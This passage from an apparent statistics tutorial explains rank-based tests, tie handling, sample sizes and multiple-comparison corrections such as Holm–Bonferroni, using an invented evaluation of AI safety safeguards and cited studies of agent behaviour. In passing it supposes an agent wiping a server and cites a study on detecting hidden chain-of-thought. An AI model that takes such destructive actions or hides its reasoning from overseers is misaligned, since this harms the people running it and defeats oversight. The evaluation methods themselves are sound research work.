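The Brunner–Munzel test also works poorly when a safeguard is very effective. Under complete separation, both variances are zero and the statistic is undefined. Even without complete separation, its confidence interval for the probability of superiority can include impossible values above 1. In an example from Schüürhuis and colleagues with groups of ten and seven, the interval ran from 0.55 to 1.05. They propose a modified test, C², whose interval for the same data runs from 0.53 to 0.93, and they give a separate rule for complete separation. They did not test C² with fewer than 15 observations per group.

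For the invented study, with two groups of 50, the Mann–Whitney and Brunner–Munzel tests will usually agree. The permutation version of Brunner–Munzel is better when the group sizes differ or an intervention visibly changes the spread.

### Ties

A tie counts as half a win for each condition. Ties leave U with fewer possible values, so the p-values in the table above no longer apply. Reassigning all the scores, ties included, to the conditions as before still gives an exact p-value.

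With a yes-or-no outcome, many scores are tied and the exact Mann–Whitney test becomes Fisher's exact test, so ranking adds nothing. In the earlier example, 4 of 10 control trials were unsafe, compared with none of 10 with the monitor. If unsafe trials are scored 1 and the rest 0, both tests give p = 0.087.

Severity scores may add nothing either. Suppose the four unsafe trials score 20, 55, 80 and 90 and the sixteen safe ones all score 0. If all four unsafe trials fall in one condition, the result is as extreme as possible whatever their scores, so the exact p-value is still 0.087. Severity affects the result only when both conditions contain unsafe trials.

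Software often gives a different answer because many programs switch to a normal approximation when the data contain ties, even in tiny samples. *Non Parametric Effect Sizes*, a guide for users of the statistical language R, includes output from R's standard function on survey answers, with a heading that mentions a "continuity correction", which indicates the approximation. For the four unsafe trials above, the approximation gives p = 0.035, so the team would report a significant result that the exact test doesn't support.

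The approximation fails here because it treats U as nearly continuous. It shifts U by half a point to allow for steps of one, but in these data the control's count is 70 and the next possible value below that is 61.5. The "exact" option in SciPy, a widely used Python library, errs in the opposite direction because it ignores ties, and gives about 0.14. A team with tied scores should therefore explicitly request a permutation p-value.

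Heavy ties are common when a language model grades the trials, because judges tend to use a few round numbers even on a scale from 0 to 100. A judge that gives only 0, 50 and 100 is in effect using a three-point scale. The approximation is much less of a concern with 50 trials per condition and scores spread over several values, but with the exact calculation there is no need to decide whether the approximation is good enough.

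### How many trials the test needs

In 1987 the statistician Gottfried Noether published a simple sample-size formula for the Mann–Whitney test. With n trials per condition and no difference between conditions, the standard error of the probability of superiority is about 1 ÷ √(6n). As in the earlier calculations, 80% power at an alpha of 0.05 requires a true effect of 2.80 standard errors. Setting P − 0.5 equal to 2.80 ÷ √(6n) and solving for the total number of trials, N = 2n, gives

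N = (z for alpha/2 + z for power)² ÷ [3(P − 0.5)²].

The table converts d into P using the bell-curve formula given earlier.

| Cohen's d | Probability of superiority | Trials per condition, Mann–Whitney | Trials per condition, t-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.714 | 29 | 26 |
| 0.5 | 0.638 | 69 | 64 |
| 0.2 | 0.556 | 414 | 394 |

With 50 trials per condition, the minimum detectable effect for the Mann–Whitney test is a probability of superiority of about 0.66. For bell-shaped scores, that corresponds to a d of 0.59, compared with about 0.57 for the t-test.

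Noether's formula assumes that there are no ties, and it overstates the number of trials needed when there are many. For the fall in unsafe actions from 40% to 16%, where P = 0.62, it gives 91 trials per condition instead of the 52 found earlier. Multiplying the result by 1 minus the sum of the cubed shares of trials at each score approximately corrects for ties. Across both conditions, 28% of trials are unsafe and 72% are safe, so the factor is 1 − (0.28³ + 0.72³) = 0.60, and 91 becomes 55. For severity scores with a large group of zeros, running the planned test on simulated data is more reliable than any formula.

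The Mann–Whitney test has only slightly less power than the t-test even when the t-test's assumptions hold. Its efficiency relative to the t-test is the number of trials the t-test needs divided by the number the Mann–Whitney test needs for the same power, in large samples. For normally distributed data, this efficiency is 3 ÷ π = 0.955, so the Mann–Whitney test needs about 5% more trials. If the intervention only shifts the distribution up or down without changing its shape, the efficiency is at least 0.864 for any shape, so the Mann–Whitney test needs at most about 16% more trials.

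The efficiency has no corresponding upper limit. For the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails, it is 1.5, so the t-test needs 50% more trials than the Mann–Whitney test. These results strongly favour ranks when an intervention shifts every score by a similar amount, but safety interventions often don't do that. The monitor, for instance, might turn some disasters into zeros and leave all other trials unchanged, and the limit of 0.864 doesn't apply to such an effect.

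### When to compare averages instead

*Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation and Measurement* (2024) warns against replacing a t-test with the Mann–Whitney test without thought, because they test different hypotheses. For a firm that cares about its total losses, the Mann–Whitney test can even suggest an effect in the wrong direction.

Suppose every control trial scores 10. With the plan, 45 of 50 trials score 5, but the other five score 100 because the plan leads the agent to wipe the server. The control scores higher in 90% of pairs, so the Mann–Whitney test gives a tiny p-value in favour of the plan. But average severity rises from 10 to 14.5. Welch's t-test gives p = 0.27, so the data don't establish that the plan is worse on average, but a team that compared the averages would not report an improvement.

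Comparing averages makes sense only if the numbers on the scale have a consistent meaning. Karch gives an example in which two groups of 10,000 patients fall into four levels of improvement. With the levels coded 1, 2, 3 and 4, the t-test finds no difference (p > 0.999). Coding the lowest level as 0 instead of 1 changes the t-test's result to p = 0.005. The Mann–Whitney test gives the same result both times because the order of the levels has not changed. A judge's score has the same weakness as this scale if nobody can explain why deleting a month of accounts is worth 40 points rather than 60.

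The t-test can be suitable for data on a coarse scale. *Parametric methods outperformed non-parametric methods in comparisons of discrete numerical variables* compared two kinds of t-test with the Mann–Whitney and Brunner–Munzel tests on scales of three to six points, with 10 to 100 observations per group, and the t-tests performed better. That result applies to numerical data, so the t-test is suitable for a count of deleted folders, which has only a few values but real units. A rank-based test is safer for a judge's labels of "minor", "serious" and "severe".

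The t-test tolerates skewed scores better than many researchers assume. According to Fagerland, it is robust even to heavy skew by the time a study has about 200 observations. In his simulations with skewed data, its false-positive rate averaged about 4% with 10 per group and close to 5% with 50. For small groups, a permutation test of averages doesn't rely on a bell curve. It still assumes that the distributions are identical under the null hypothesis, so unequal spread and unequal group sizes can make its results misleading, as they can with the Mann–Whitney test. As with Brunner–Munzel, the remedy is to recalculate Welch's t for each split instead of the raw difference in averages.

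As with the exact tests for rates, researchers should choose a test before they see the data. Fagerland advises against letting a preliminary test of normality decide, and suspects that some researchers prefer whichever test gives the smaller p-value. The firm in the invented study could name average severity as its main graded outcome and report the probability of superiority alongside it. If an evaluation uses an uncalibrated judge, it would be better to make the probability of superiority the main outcome and report average severity alongside it.

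### The exact test in a study of agent societies

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, used the Mann–Whitney test on samples of about the size discussed here. The study introduces SILICA, a set of games in which groups of language-model agents cooperate, bargain or agree on names. One aim is to test whether behaviour changes with details of the set-up, such as the order in which two actions appear. In the games with repeated rounds, each model had 30 runs in the standard set-up and 10 in each altered one.

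Bin Tareaf compared each altered set-up with the standard one using the exact test conditional on ties, gave Cliff's delta as the effect size, and applied the Holm correction within each family of tests. The exact version was a good choice because the data were full of ties. Many models behaved identically in every run, and several cooperated in 100% of rounds in all 30 standard runs. Bin Tareaf's stated reason for avoiding the normal approximation was that reported p-values should never be smaller than the sample sizes allow. For example, if all 30 runs in one set-up fail and all 10 in the other succeed, the approximation gives about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the exact probability of that split is 1.2 × 10⁻⁹.

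Listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered the cooperation rate of one model, Qwen3-14B, by 58 points. Cliff's delta was −1.00, meaning that every one of the 10 altered runs was less cooperative than every one of the 30 standard runs. Giving another model, Gemma-2, a self-interested persona lowered its rate by 100 points, to zero, and the delta was also −1.00. Cliff's delta cannot show how far apart two groups are once they no longer overlap, so the study usefully reports the change in the original units as well.

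A run of the naming game succeeded if the agents settled on a shared name. When the persona of the model Phi-3 appeared as a table instead of a sentence, the success rate fell from 90% to 0%, a delta of −0.90.

The one-shot games had only 6 standard runs and 2 runs in each altered set-up, with 50 games per run. Bin Tareaf treats the run as the unit of analysis and calls these results descriptive, because two runs cannot support a statistical test. There are 28 ways to choose 2 runs from 8, so even if both altered runs scored above all 6 standard runs, or both below, the p-value would be 2 ÷ 28 = 0.07. Counting the 100 games in the two altered runs as separate observations would have ignored any correlation between games in the same run. Bin Tareaf excludes comparisons with fewer than three runs on either side from the significance tests.

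SILICA's tests compare groups of 30 and 10, which makes them vulnerable to unequal spread. If an altered set-up doubled the standard deviation of a model's behaviour without making it more or less cooperative overall, the Mann–Whitney test would give a false positive about 10% of the time before correction. This doesn't threaten the results with complete separation, but it could matter for comparisons close to the significance threshold. A permutation version of the Brunner–Munzel test would be a useful check on those.

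## How does the Holm–Bonferroni correction decide what is significant?

The invented study compares five interventions with one control, so it has five chances of a false positive. Suppose none of the interventions works and the five tests are independent. At an alpha of 0.05, the probability that all five tests avoid a false positive is 0.95⁵ = 0.77, so 23% of such studies would have at least one. With twenty tests, the probability of at least one false positive rises to 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

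The probability of at least one false positive in a set of comparisons is the family-wise error rate, and the set is the family. Here the family is the five comparisons with the control. (Deciding what belongs in a family is a separate problem.)

These five tests are not quite independent, because they share a control. If the control trials happen to go badly, all five interventions look good. With groups of equal size, sharing a control lowers the family-wise error rate from 23% to about 18%, but false positives also tend to occur together.

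### Bonferroni's rule

The Bonferroni correction divides alpha by the number of comparisons, m. With five comparisons, a p-value must be at or below 0.05 ÷ 5 = 0.01 to count as significant.

The reasoning uses Boole's inequality, by which the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. Five tests with a 1% false-positive rate each therefore have a family-wise error rate of at most 5%. This holds whether or not the tests are independent, because overlap between false positives only lowers the chance of getting at least one.

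The correction lowers power. With 50 trials per condition, the power to detect a drop in the unsafe rate from 40% to 20% falls from about 60% to 37%.

### Holm's method

Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, showed how to recover some of that power without any new assumptions. The method, now usually called Holm–Bonferroni, has four steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
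2. Compare the smallest with α ÷ m. If it is above this threshold, stop, and nothing is significant.
3. Otherwise, count it as significant and compare the next p-value with α ÷ (m − 1), the one after that with α ÷ (m − 2), and so on.
4. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. That comparison and all those after it are not significant.

Suppose the team compares average severity under each intervention with the control's and gets the p-values in this table.

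| Intervention | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Holm's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.004 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | significant |
| Instruction | 0.011 | 0.0100 | 0.0125 | significant |
| Monitor | 0.020 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 | not significant, so stop |
| Plan | 0.030 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 | not significant |
| Reminder | 0.240 | 0.0100 | 0.0500 | not significant |

Without correction, everything except the reminder is significant. Under Bonferroni, only the training is significant. Under Holm's method, the instruction is significant too, because its p-value of 0.011 is just above Bonferroni's threshold of 0.01 but below Holm's threshold of 0.0125.

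The threshold can loosen after each significant result, such as the one for the training. If the training really works, only the other four interventions could produce a false positive, so dividing alpha by four is enough. If it doesn't work, the family already contains a false positive, and further ones don't affect the family-wise error rate.

### Adjusted p-values

Researchers often report the results of Holm's method as adjusted p-values, which readers can compare directly with alpha. Aickin and Gensler (1996), in *Adjusting for multiple testing when reporting research results*, suspected that public health researchers had neglected the method because statisticians had presented it as a rule for rejecting hypotheses rather than a way to adjust p-values.

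With the p-values sorted as p₍₁₎ ≤ p₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ p₍ₘ₎, the Holm-adjusted value for the i-th is

adjusted p₍ᵢ₎ = the largest of (m − j + 1) × p₍ⱼ₎ for j = 1, …, i, capped at 1.

In other words, we multiply the smallest p-value by m, the next by m − 1 and so on, and never let the result fall as we go down the list. For the invented study:

- training: 5 × 0.004 = 0.020
- instruction: 4 × 0.011 = 0.044
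- monitor: 3 × 0.020 = 0.060
- plan: 2 × 0.030 = 0.060
- reminder: 1 × 0.240 = 0.240

The running maximum makes no difference here, but it would if the plan's p-value were 0.025. Multiplying by 2 would give 0.050, making the plan significant even though the monitor, with a smaller p-value, is not. The running maximum would raise the plan's adjusted value to 0.060 to match the monitor's, so neither would be significant. The step-by-step version would give the same result because it would stop at the monitor.

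### Why it works

Suppose m₀ of the m interventions have no effect. By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one of these m₀ interventions gets a p-value at or below α ÷ m₀ is at most m₀ × (α ÷ m₀) = α. We need to show that Holm's method gives a false positive only when this happens.

If the method counts any useless interventions as significant, it reaches the first of them at some step i. The i − 1 interventions before it all work. Only m − m₀ interventions work, so i − 1 ≤ m − m₀, which rearranges to m − i + 1 ≥ m₀. The useless intervention's p-value was at or below α ÷ (m − i + 1), so it was also at or below α ÷ m₀. The probability that any of the m₀ useless interventions has a p-value that low is at most α, so the probability that the method counts any of them as significant is also at most α.

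For example, if the monitor, plan and reminder were all useless, a false positive would require at least one of their p-values to be at or below 0.05 ÷ 3 = 0.0167. That happens at most 5% of the time, however the three tests are related and whatever the other two interventions do. Statisticians call this strong control of the family-wise error rate, whereas weak control covers only the case where every intervention is useless.

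The proof assumes that each p-value is valid on its own, so the correction cannot fix p-values that were too small to begin with, for example because the analysis treated repeated runs of a few scenarios as independent evidence.

### What it gains over Bonferroni

Holm's method never finds fewer significant results than Bonferroni. Its thresholds are all at least α ÷ m, so a p-value that passes Bonferroni also passes Holm's method, as do all the smaller p-values before it in the list.

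Holm's method gains the most over Bonferroni when some effects are obvious. Holm gives an example with ten independent one-sided tests. Four have no true effect, four have effects so large that they are almost certain to be detected, and two have true effects of 3 standard errors. Bonferroni detects both of the 3-standard-error effects in 43.9% of studies, and Holm's method detects both in 56.5%. If almost none of the tested effects are real, the thresholds rarely loosen, and the two methods give nearly the same results.

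Cartagena and Teixeira had many obvious effects but used plain Bonferroni, which set the threshold at 0.05 ÷ 18 = 0.0028. Two of their 18 comparisons failed to meet it. Holm's method would have tested those two at 0.025 and 0.05, so the fall in Claude's safe rate (reported p = 0.007) would have passed. That result would still be doubtful because the test did not account for repeated runs. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), a study of language-model evaluation, one candidate passed Holm's method after six others had, but did not meet the Bonferroni threshold.

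Unmodified Bonferroni has two advantages over Holm's method, although *Adjust P-values for Multiple Comparisons* in R Documentation, the guide to R's standard correction function, states that there seems to be no reason to use it. That is nearly right for deciding what is significant. But Bonferroni limits the expected number of false positives to alpha, which Holm's method doesn't guarantee, and it gives matching confidence intervals. Holm notes that his method cannot produce narrower intervals than Bonferroni's, which for five comparisons are 99% intervals. The instruction's p-value is 0.011, so its 99% interval includes zero even though Holm's method counts it as significant. A team that reports Holm's results with Bonferroni's intervals should explain the mismatch.

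Holm also described a weighted version for families in which some comparisons matter more. The procedure tests interventions in order of p-value divided by weight, and each gets a share of alpha in proportion to its weight among those remaining. The monitor is the only intervention with a substantial yearly cost, so the firm might give it a weight of 3 and the others 1. The training passes at 0.05 × 1/7 = 0.0071. The monitor, with a p-value of 0.020, passes at 0.05 × 3/6 = 0.025. The instruction passes at 0.05 × 1/3 = 0.0167, and the plan fails at 0.025. Three interventions are now significant instead of two. The guarantee holds only if the firm sets the weights before seeing the data, since it could otherwise choose weights to favour whichever result had just missed significance.

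### Closed testing

Holm's method is a special case of closed testing. For every possible group of interventions, we test the hypothesis that no intervention in the group works. Five interventions form 31 such groups. An intervention counts as significant only if the test rejects the hypothesis for every group that includes it.

The principle controls the family-wise error rate because the interventions that truly don't work form one of these groups, and any false positive requires rejecting that group's hypothesis. That hypothesis is true, so a valid test rejects it with probability at most alpha.

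Hommel (1988) explains in *A Stagewise Rejective Multiple Test Procedure Based on a Modified Bonferroni Test* that using Bonferroni within each group leads directly to Holm's method. The monitor does not reach significance because the smallest p-value in the group containing the monitor, plan and reminder is 0.020, which is above the threshold of 0.0167 for a group of three. Holm's procedure gives the same result in at most five comparisons, without checking all 31 groups.

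A better test within each group gives a more powerful method overall. *The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control* (2012) generalises the idea to step-by-step methods. If each step controls the error rate in a limited sense and the procedure meets a simple monotonicity condition, the whole procedure controls the error rate too.

Logical relations between comparisons can also allow less strict thresholds. If a team compared all ten pairs of five conditions, Holm's first two thresholds would be 0.05 ÷ 10 and 0.05 ÷ 9. But if any two conditions differ, at most six of the ten pairs can be equal, so an improvement by Juliet Shaffer, described by Hommel, uses 0.05 ÷ 6 at the second step. This doesn't help when every comparison is with a control, because any combination of interventions might work.

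### Alternatives that assume more

The Šidák correction replaces α ÷ m with 1 − (1 − α)^(1/m), the threshold that makes the family-wise error rate exactly α when the tests are independent and none of the interventions has an effect. For five tests at α = 0.05, the threshold is 0.0102 instead of 0.0100. The same substitution works at each step of Holm's method, but as Holm says, the increase in power is small. The substitution doesn't change any of the results in the invented study.

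*A Sharper Bonferroni Procedure for Multiple Tests of Significance* (Hochberg, 1988) uses Holm's thresholds but starts from the largest p-value. The method works down to the first p-value at or below its threshold, then counts that comparison and all those with smaller p-values as significant. If all five interventions had p = 0.04, Hochberg's method would count all of them as significant because 0.04 is below the largest threshold, 0.05, while Holm's would count none because it starts with the smallest threshold, 0.01. Both methods find two significant results in the invented study.

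Hochberg's method relies on a test by R. J. Simes, which rejects the hypothesis for a group of k interventions if, for at least one j from 1 to k, the j-th smallest p-value is at or below j × α ÷ k. Hommel's method applies the Simes test to every group in a closed procedure. This makes the monitor significant, for a total of three, because the second-smallest p-value in the group that previously kept it from being significant is 0.030, which is below 2 × 0.05 ÷ 3 = 0.033.

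According to R Documentation, both methods are valid if the tests are independent or non-negatively associated, which roughly means that their errors tend to go in the same direction. A shared control usually produces that kind of association, but the monitor's significance under Hommel's method still depends on this assumption, which Holm's method does not need.

Dunnett's test is designed for comparing several treatments with one control, as here. It calculates how the comparisons are correlated instead of allowing for the worst case. For five interventions in large, equal groups, its threshold is about 0.012 instead of Bonferroni's 0.010, which is enough to make the instruction's result significant. A step-by-step version loosens the threshold at each step, as Holm's method does. Its third threshold is about 0.019, so the monitor's p-value of 0.020 is just too high to be significant.

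Holm compared the step-by-step Dunnett test with his own method for nine treatments and a control, with four observations in each group. The largest t-statistic had to exceed 2.54 to be significant under Dunnett's test and 2.71 under Holm's, a gap that shrank to zero by the last step. In its standard form, Dunnett's test assumes bell-shaped data with the same spread in every condition, and severity scores with many zeros will not meet those assumptions. Holm's method works with p-values from any valid test, including Fisher's, Boschloo's and Mann–Whitney. For a small evaluation with such data, this flexibility usually matters more than Dunnett's slightly lower thresholds.

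### The false discovery rate

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed controlling a different quantity, the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among a study's significant results. The share counts as zero when no results are significant. One false positive among twenty significant results matters less by this measure than one among two.

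The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure compares the i-th smallest p-value with i × α ÷ m. It finds the largest p-value at or below its threshold, then counts that result and all those with smaller p-values as significant. In the invented study, the thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The plan's p-value of 0.030 is the fourth smallest and is below 0.04, so four interventions are significant, the same four as without correction.

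In a medical trial used as an example in their paper, the extra power made a reduction in deaths significant. The trial compared two treatments for heart attack in 421 patients, with 15 comparisons of cardiac and other events. The p-value for mortality was 0.0095, the fourth smallest. Only the three smaller p-values met Bonferroni's threshold of 0.0033, but mortality met the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold for the fourth result, which was 0.0133.

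When every intervention is useless, every significant result is a false positive, so the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate and Benjamini–Hochberg keeps both at 5%. When some interventions work, it no longer limits the family-wise error rate to 5%. With two obviously effective interventions and three useless ones, the chance of at least one false positive is about 9% if the tests are independent. The chance can be much higher in larger families. In Hommel's example of 100 independent tests, half with unmistakable effects and half with none, it is 72.5%.

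Benjamini and Hochberg proved their result for independent tests. It also holds for some kinds of positive dependence, including the kind a shared control typically creates. A later version by Benjamini and Yekutieli holds under any dependence but divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. For five comparisons the divisor is 2.28, and only the effect of the training remains significant.

The choice depends on what the firm will do with the results. Benjamini and Hochberg themselves say that the family-wise error rate is important when several new treatments are compared with a standard and researchers choose one of the significant ones. The firm is in that position if it plans to install a single safeguard, because the one it chooses could be a false positive. If it only wants a shortlist for a larger study, it can tolerate a few false positives, so it is sensible to control the false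 discovery rate instead.

### What each verdict guarantees

| Method | Significant interventions | What it limits to 5% | Main assumption beyond valid p-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | false positives in each test separately | none |
| Bonferroni | 1 | any false positive in the family | none |
| Holm | 2 | any false positive in the family | none |
| Hochberg | 2 | any false positive in the family | independence or non-negative association |
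| Hommel | 3 | any false positive in the family | independence or non-negative association |
| Dunnett | 2 | any false positive in the family | bell-shaped data, equal spread |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 4 | expected share of false positives | independence or suitable positive dependence |

These guarantees describe how a method behaves over many studies. Being significant under Holm doesn't mean that the training and instruction each have a 95% chance of working, just as a single significant p-value doesn't. Benjamini–Hochberg's 5% limit applies to the average share of false results across studies, so it doesn't cap the share among these four, which can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%.

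A result that is not significant after correction also doesn't show that an intervention has no effect. Correction raises the standard of proof but doesn't change the monitor's estimated benefit. In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026), seven of sixteen comparisons were significant without correction and six after Holm's. The one that dropped out was a negative control, a task where the researchers expected no effect, so the correction probably removed a false positive. The paper still warns that non-significance does not establish equivalence. It reports raw, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg p-values side by side, so readers can apply whichever standard suits their decision.

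### When the test matters as much as the correction

In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026) had teams of language-model agents write business reports about 43 laptops. Each laptop got one report from a team whose manager could send work back for revision and one from a team whose manager could only comment. Five models judged the reports, and the teams whose manager could only comment scored higher.

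The study had two main outcomes, Utility and Writing Clarity, and a second family of six detailed outcomes. The table shows both main outcomes and the two strongest detailed ones.

| Outcome | t-test, uncorrected | Wilcoxon, uncorrected | t-test, after Holm | Wilcoxon, after Holm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Writing Clarity | 0.030 | 0.051 | 0.030 | 0.051 |
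| Strategic Depth | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.021 | 0.041 |
| Conciseness | 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.084 |

Writing Clarity is still significant after Holm's correction under the t-test but not under the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. Its Wilcoxon p-value was already above 0.05 before the correction, which multiplies the larger of two p-values by 1.

For Conciseness, the correction changes the result of one of the two tests. Both tests give an uncorrected p-value below 0.05. Each p-value is the second smallest of six, so Holm's method multiplies it by 5, and only the t-test p-value stays below 0.05. The paper's main text describes Strategic Depth as the only detailed outcome to remain significant after correction, but Conciseness also remains significant by the t-test, which is the paper's primary test.

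Agachan and colleagues treat Utility as their robust result and call the Writing Clarity effect "real in direction and fragile in significance". In their other checks, removing any one of three judges raises the t-test's p-value for Writing Clarity to between 0.055 and 0.083, while Utility remains significant. A p-value of 0.051 is hardly weaker evidence than one of 0.049, but a result whose p-value rises above 0.05 under several reasonable analyses needs more data before anyone relies on it.

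### How many leaderboard ranks are real?

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents software for comparing language models and demonstrates it on published scores for nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 14,042 questions. The models date from 2024 or earlier and score between 69.4% and 89.9%. Nine models form 36 pairs, so Chandrahas applied Holm's method to all 36 comparisons and then looked at the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking.

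Three of the eight comparisons were not significant after the correction, even with 14,042 questions. In those three, Claude 3.5 Sonnet led GPT-4o by 0.8 points, Llama 3 70B led Nemotron-4 340B by 1.0, and GPT-3.5 Turbo led Llama 3 8B by 1.3.

The running maximum gave all three the same adjusted p-value, 0.065. A simple test on the published scores gives unadjusted p-values of roughly 0.017, 0.025 and 0.029 for these gaps, the three largest of the 36. Holm's method compares the smallest of the three with 0.05 ÷ 3 = 0.0167. Once that result is non-significant, the other two are as well, including the 0.029, which would otherwise have been compared with 0.05.

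The result is therefore close. Hochberg's method, which starts with the largest p-value, would count all 36 differences as significant because 0.029 is below 0.05. Only the total scores were public, so Chandrahas could not match the models' answers question by question. Since the same questions tend to be hard for different models, a paired test would probably have had more power, and Chandrahas describes three as an upper bound on the number of non-significant gaps.

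The other five neighbouring gaps all had an adjusted p-value of 0.0036, apparently the smallest the analysis could produce. A permutation test with 9,999 random reassignments cannot give a p-value below 1 ÷ 10,000, and multiplying that by the 36 comparisons in the family gives 0.0036. With only 500 reassignments, the smallest adjusted value would be 0.072, and no difference could be significant, however large. Larger families therefore need more reassignments.

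### Common errors

*Adjusted p-values for simultaneous inference* gives the correct rule, which is to compare an adjusted p-value with the chosen alpha itself. Comparing it with an alpha that has already been divided corrects twice. In the invented study, the training's adjusted value is 0.020, which is significant at 0.05. If it were compared with 0.01 instead, the study would appear to have found no significant effect. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) follows the correct rule, using R's function for the adjustment and 0.05 as the threshold throughout.

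Another mistake is to continue testing after the first failure. If the plan's p-value were 0.025, it would equal its threshold, and a researcher who checked each row of the table separately would call it significant. Under Holm's method it is not significant, because testing stops at the monitor. The researcher would in effect be using part of Hochberg's method, which would also count the monitor as significant but needs the extra assumption about dependence.

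Leaving out the running maximum causes the same problem in adjusted p-values. The supplement to the study of agent teams seems to contain this error. Among its six Wilcoxon results, the fourth-smallest p-value has an adjusted value of 1.000, but the fifth and sixth have 0.977 when they should also have 1.000. None of these results was near significance, so the error changed no conclusion.

The most damaging mistake is to correct only the results that were significant before correction. If the team drops the reminder and applies Holm's method to the other four p-values, the adjusted values are 0.016, 0.033, 0.040 and 0.040, so all four remain significant. But the reminder could also have produced a false positive, so it counts towards m even if the team doesn't report it. R's function can take the full number of comparisons as a separate input. For Holm's method, it then treats every missing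 p-value as larger than all the reported ones, so entering the four values with a total of five gives the correct adjusted values for those four.

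## Which comparisons must be corrected together?

Holm's method tests the smallest p-value against alpha divided by the number of comparisons in the family, so researchers have to decide which comparisons belong to the family. Suppose the instruction gives p = 0.012 and every other intervention gives a larger value. In a family of four, the threshold is 0.05 ÷ 4 = 0.0125, and the instruction is significant. In a family of five, the threshold is 0.010, and no intervention is significant. A team could therefore report the instruction as a working safeguard if it had tested the reminder a month earlier and written it up separately, but not if it had run the same trials as one study.

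### Five, ten, fifteen or thirty

Suppose the team repeats the invented study on three language models. Five interventions, two outcomes and three models make 30 comparisons, which the team could group in at least four ways.

| Family | Comparisons in each | Number of families | Threshold for the smallest p-value | Upper limit on the chance of any false positive in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
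| One outcome on one model | 5 | 6 | 0.0100 | 30% |
| Both outcomes on one model | 10 | 3 | 0.0050 | 15% |
| One outcome on all models | 15 | 2 | 0.0033 | 10% |
| Everything | 30 | 1 | 0.0017 | 5% |

The last column uses a family-wise error rate of 5% for each family. If the smallest p-value in the study is 0.004, for the effect of the training on one model, it is significant in a family of 5 or 10 but not in a family of 15 or 30.

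Researchers can often choose the right row by considering how the results will be used, though there is no formula for it. Comparisons belong together when a false positive in any of them would lead to the same mistaken claim or decision. A firm that uses one model and will install whichever safeguard does best on it has a family of 5 comparisons, or 10 if a good result on either outcome would persuade it. A researcher who would announce a success on any of the three models has a family of 15, or 30 if either outcome would count.

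A claim needs no correction if it is made only when every test it rests on is significant. Suppose the team will say that the training works on all three models only if all three tests are significant. If the training does nothing on one model, the claim requires a false positive on that model, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring all three results lowers power, however. With independent tests and 60% power on each model, all three are significant in only 22% of studies.

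### The case against routine correction

The best-known objections to correction come from medical research. *Dealing with multiple testing* (2020) describes Rothman's *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990) as the clearest statement of the case against it. Perneger added other objections in *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments* (1998).

Rothman starts from the fact that running more tests does not make any one of them less reliable. If the reminder does nothing, its test has a 5% chance of a false positive whether the team runs one test or thirty. But thirty tests of useless interventions produce 1.5 false positives on average, which matters to a firm that looks through all thirty results and acts on the best one.

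Perneger mainly objects that correction makes the meaning of a finding depend on how many other tests the researchers ran. Adding a useless reminder to the study can make the instruction's effect no longer statistically significant, even though nothing about the instruction has changed. A team that tests several safeguards in one study therefore faces a stricter standard than one that publishes a separate paper on each.

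Trying more things doesn't change the instruction's estimate or its ordinary confidence interval, but it does raise the chance that a team which promotes its best result will promote a useless one. Perneger's complaint is still a good argument against correcting mechanically for everything in a paper, because the boundaries of a paper are arbitrary.

Perneger also objects that the Bonferroni method concerns the joint null hypothesis that every individual null hypothesis is true, which researchers rarely care about. He compares it to a doctor who orders 20 laboratory tests and learns only that some are abnormal. Frane points out in reply that this describes a single overall test. Bonferroni and similar methods let researchers draw a conclusion about each intervention, and their guarantee holds even when some of the interventions work.

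Rothman makes the objection on more philosophical grounds. He argues that researchers who routinely correct treat chance as the first explanation for whatever they observe, whereas empirical science rests on the assumption that nature follows regular laws. This argument is weaker for language models, because their software draws tokens at random. An extra sentence in a prompt could also quite realistically have little or no effect.

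Both authors add that reducing false positives increases false negatives. In the earlier example of a fall from 40% to 20%, power drops to 37% at the strictest threshold for a family of five and to 18% at the strictest threshold for a family of thirty. A team that considers a missed safeguard the worse mistake can set a looser alpha for the whole family, perhaps 0.10, and report that choice. This still limits the chance of any false positive in the family to the chosen alpha, whereas without correction that chance grows with every test.

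Perneger recommends describing which tests the researchers ran and why. Researchers should do this anyway, since readers can then apply Holm's method themselves. It is less convincing as a substitute for correction, because many people will see a headline about one significant result and never see the other 29 results.

Savitz and Olshan (1998) go further in *Describing Data Requires No Adjustment for Multiple Comparisons*, arguing that researchers should rarely use hypothesis tests and should not base them on p-values. Their opponent, Thompson, agrees on both points but holds that researchers who do use p-values should adjust them. A study that reports only estimates and intervals makes no yes-or-no claims that need correcting, but in practice readers given thirty intervals will look for the ones that exclude zero.

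### Correcting according to the claim

A middle position is that the claim being made should determine which comparisons are corrected together. "At least one of these five interventions works" needs correction, because a false positive for any of the five would appear to support it. "The monitor works" may not need correction if the team chose the monitor beforehand and would have reported its result either way, because the chance of a false claim is then 5%, however many other interventions were in the study.

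A team can check which kind of claim it is making by asking whether it would have said the same about a different training if that one had done best. If so, the claim is about the best of the five trainings, even if the sentence names only one.

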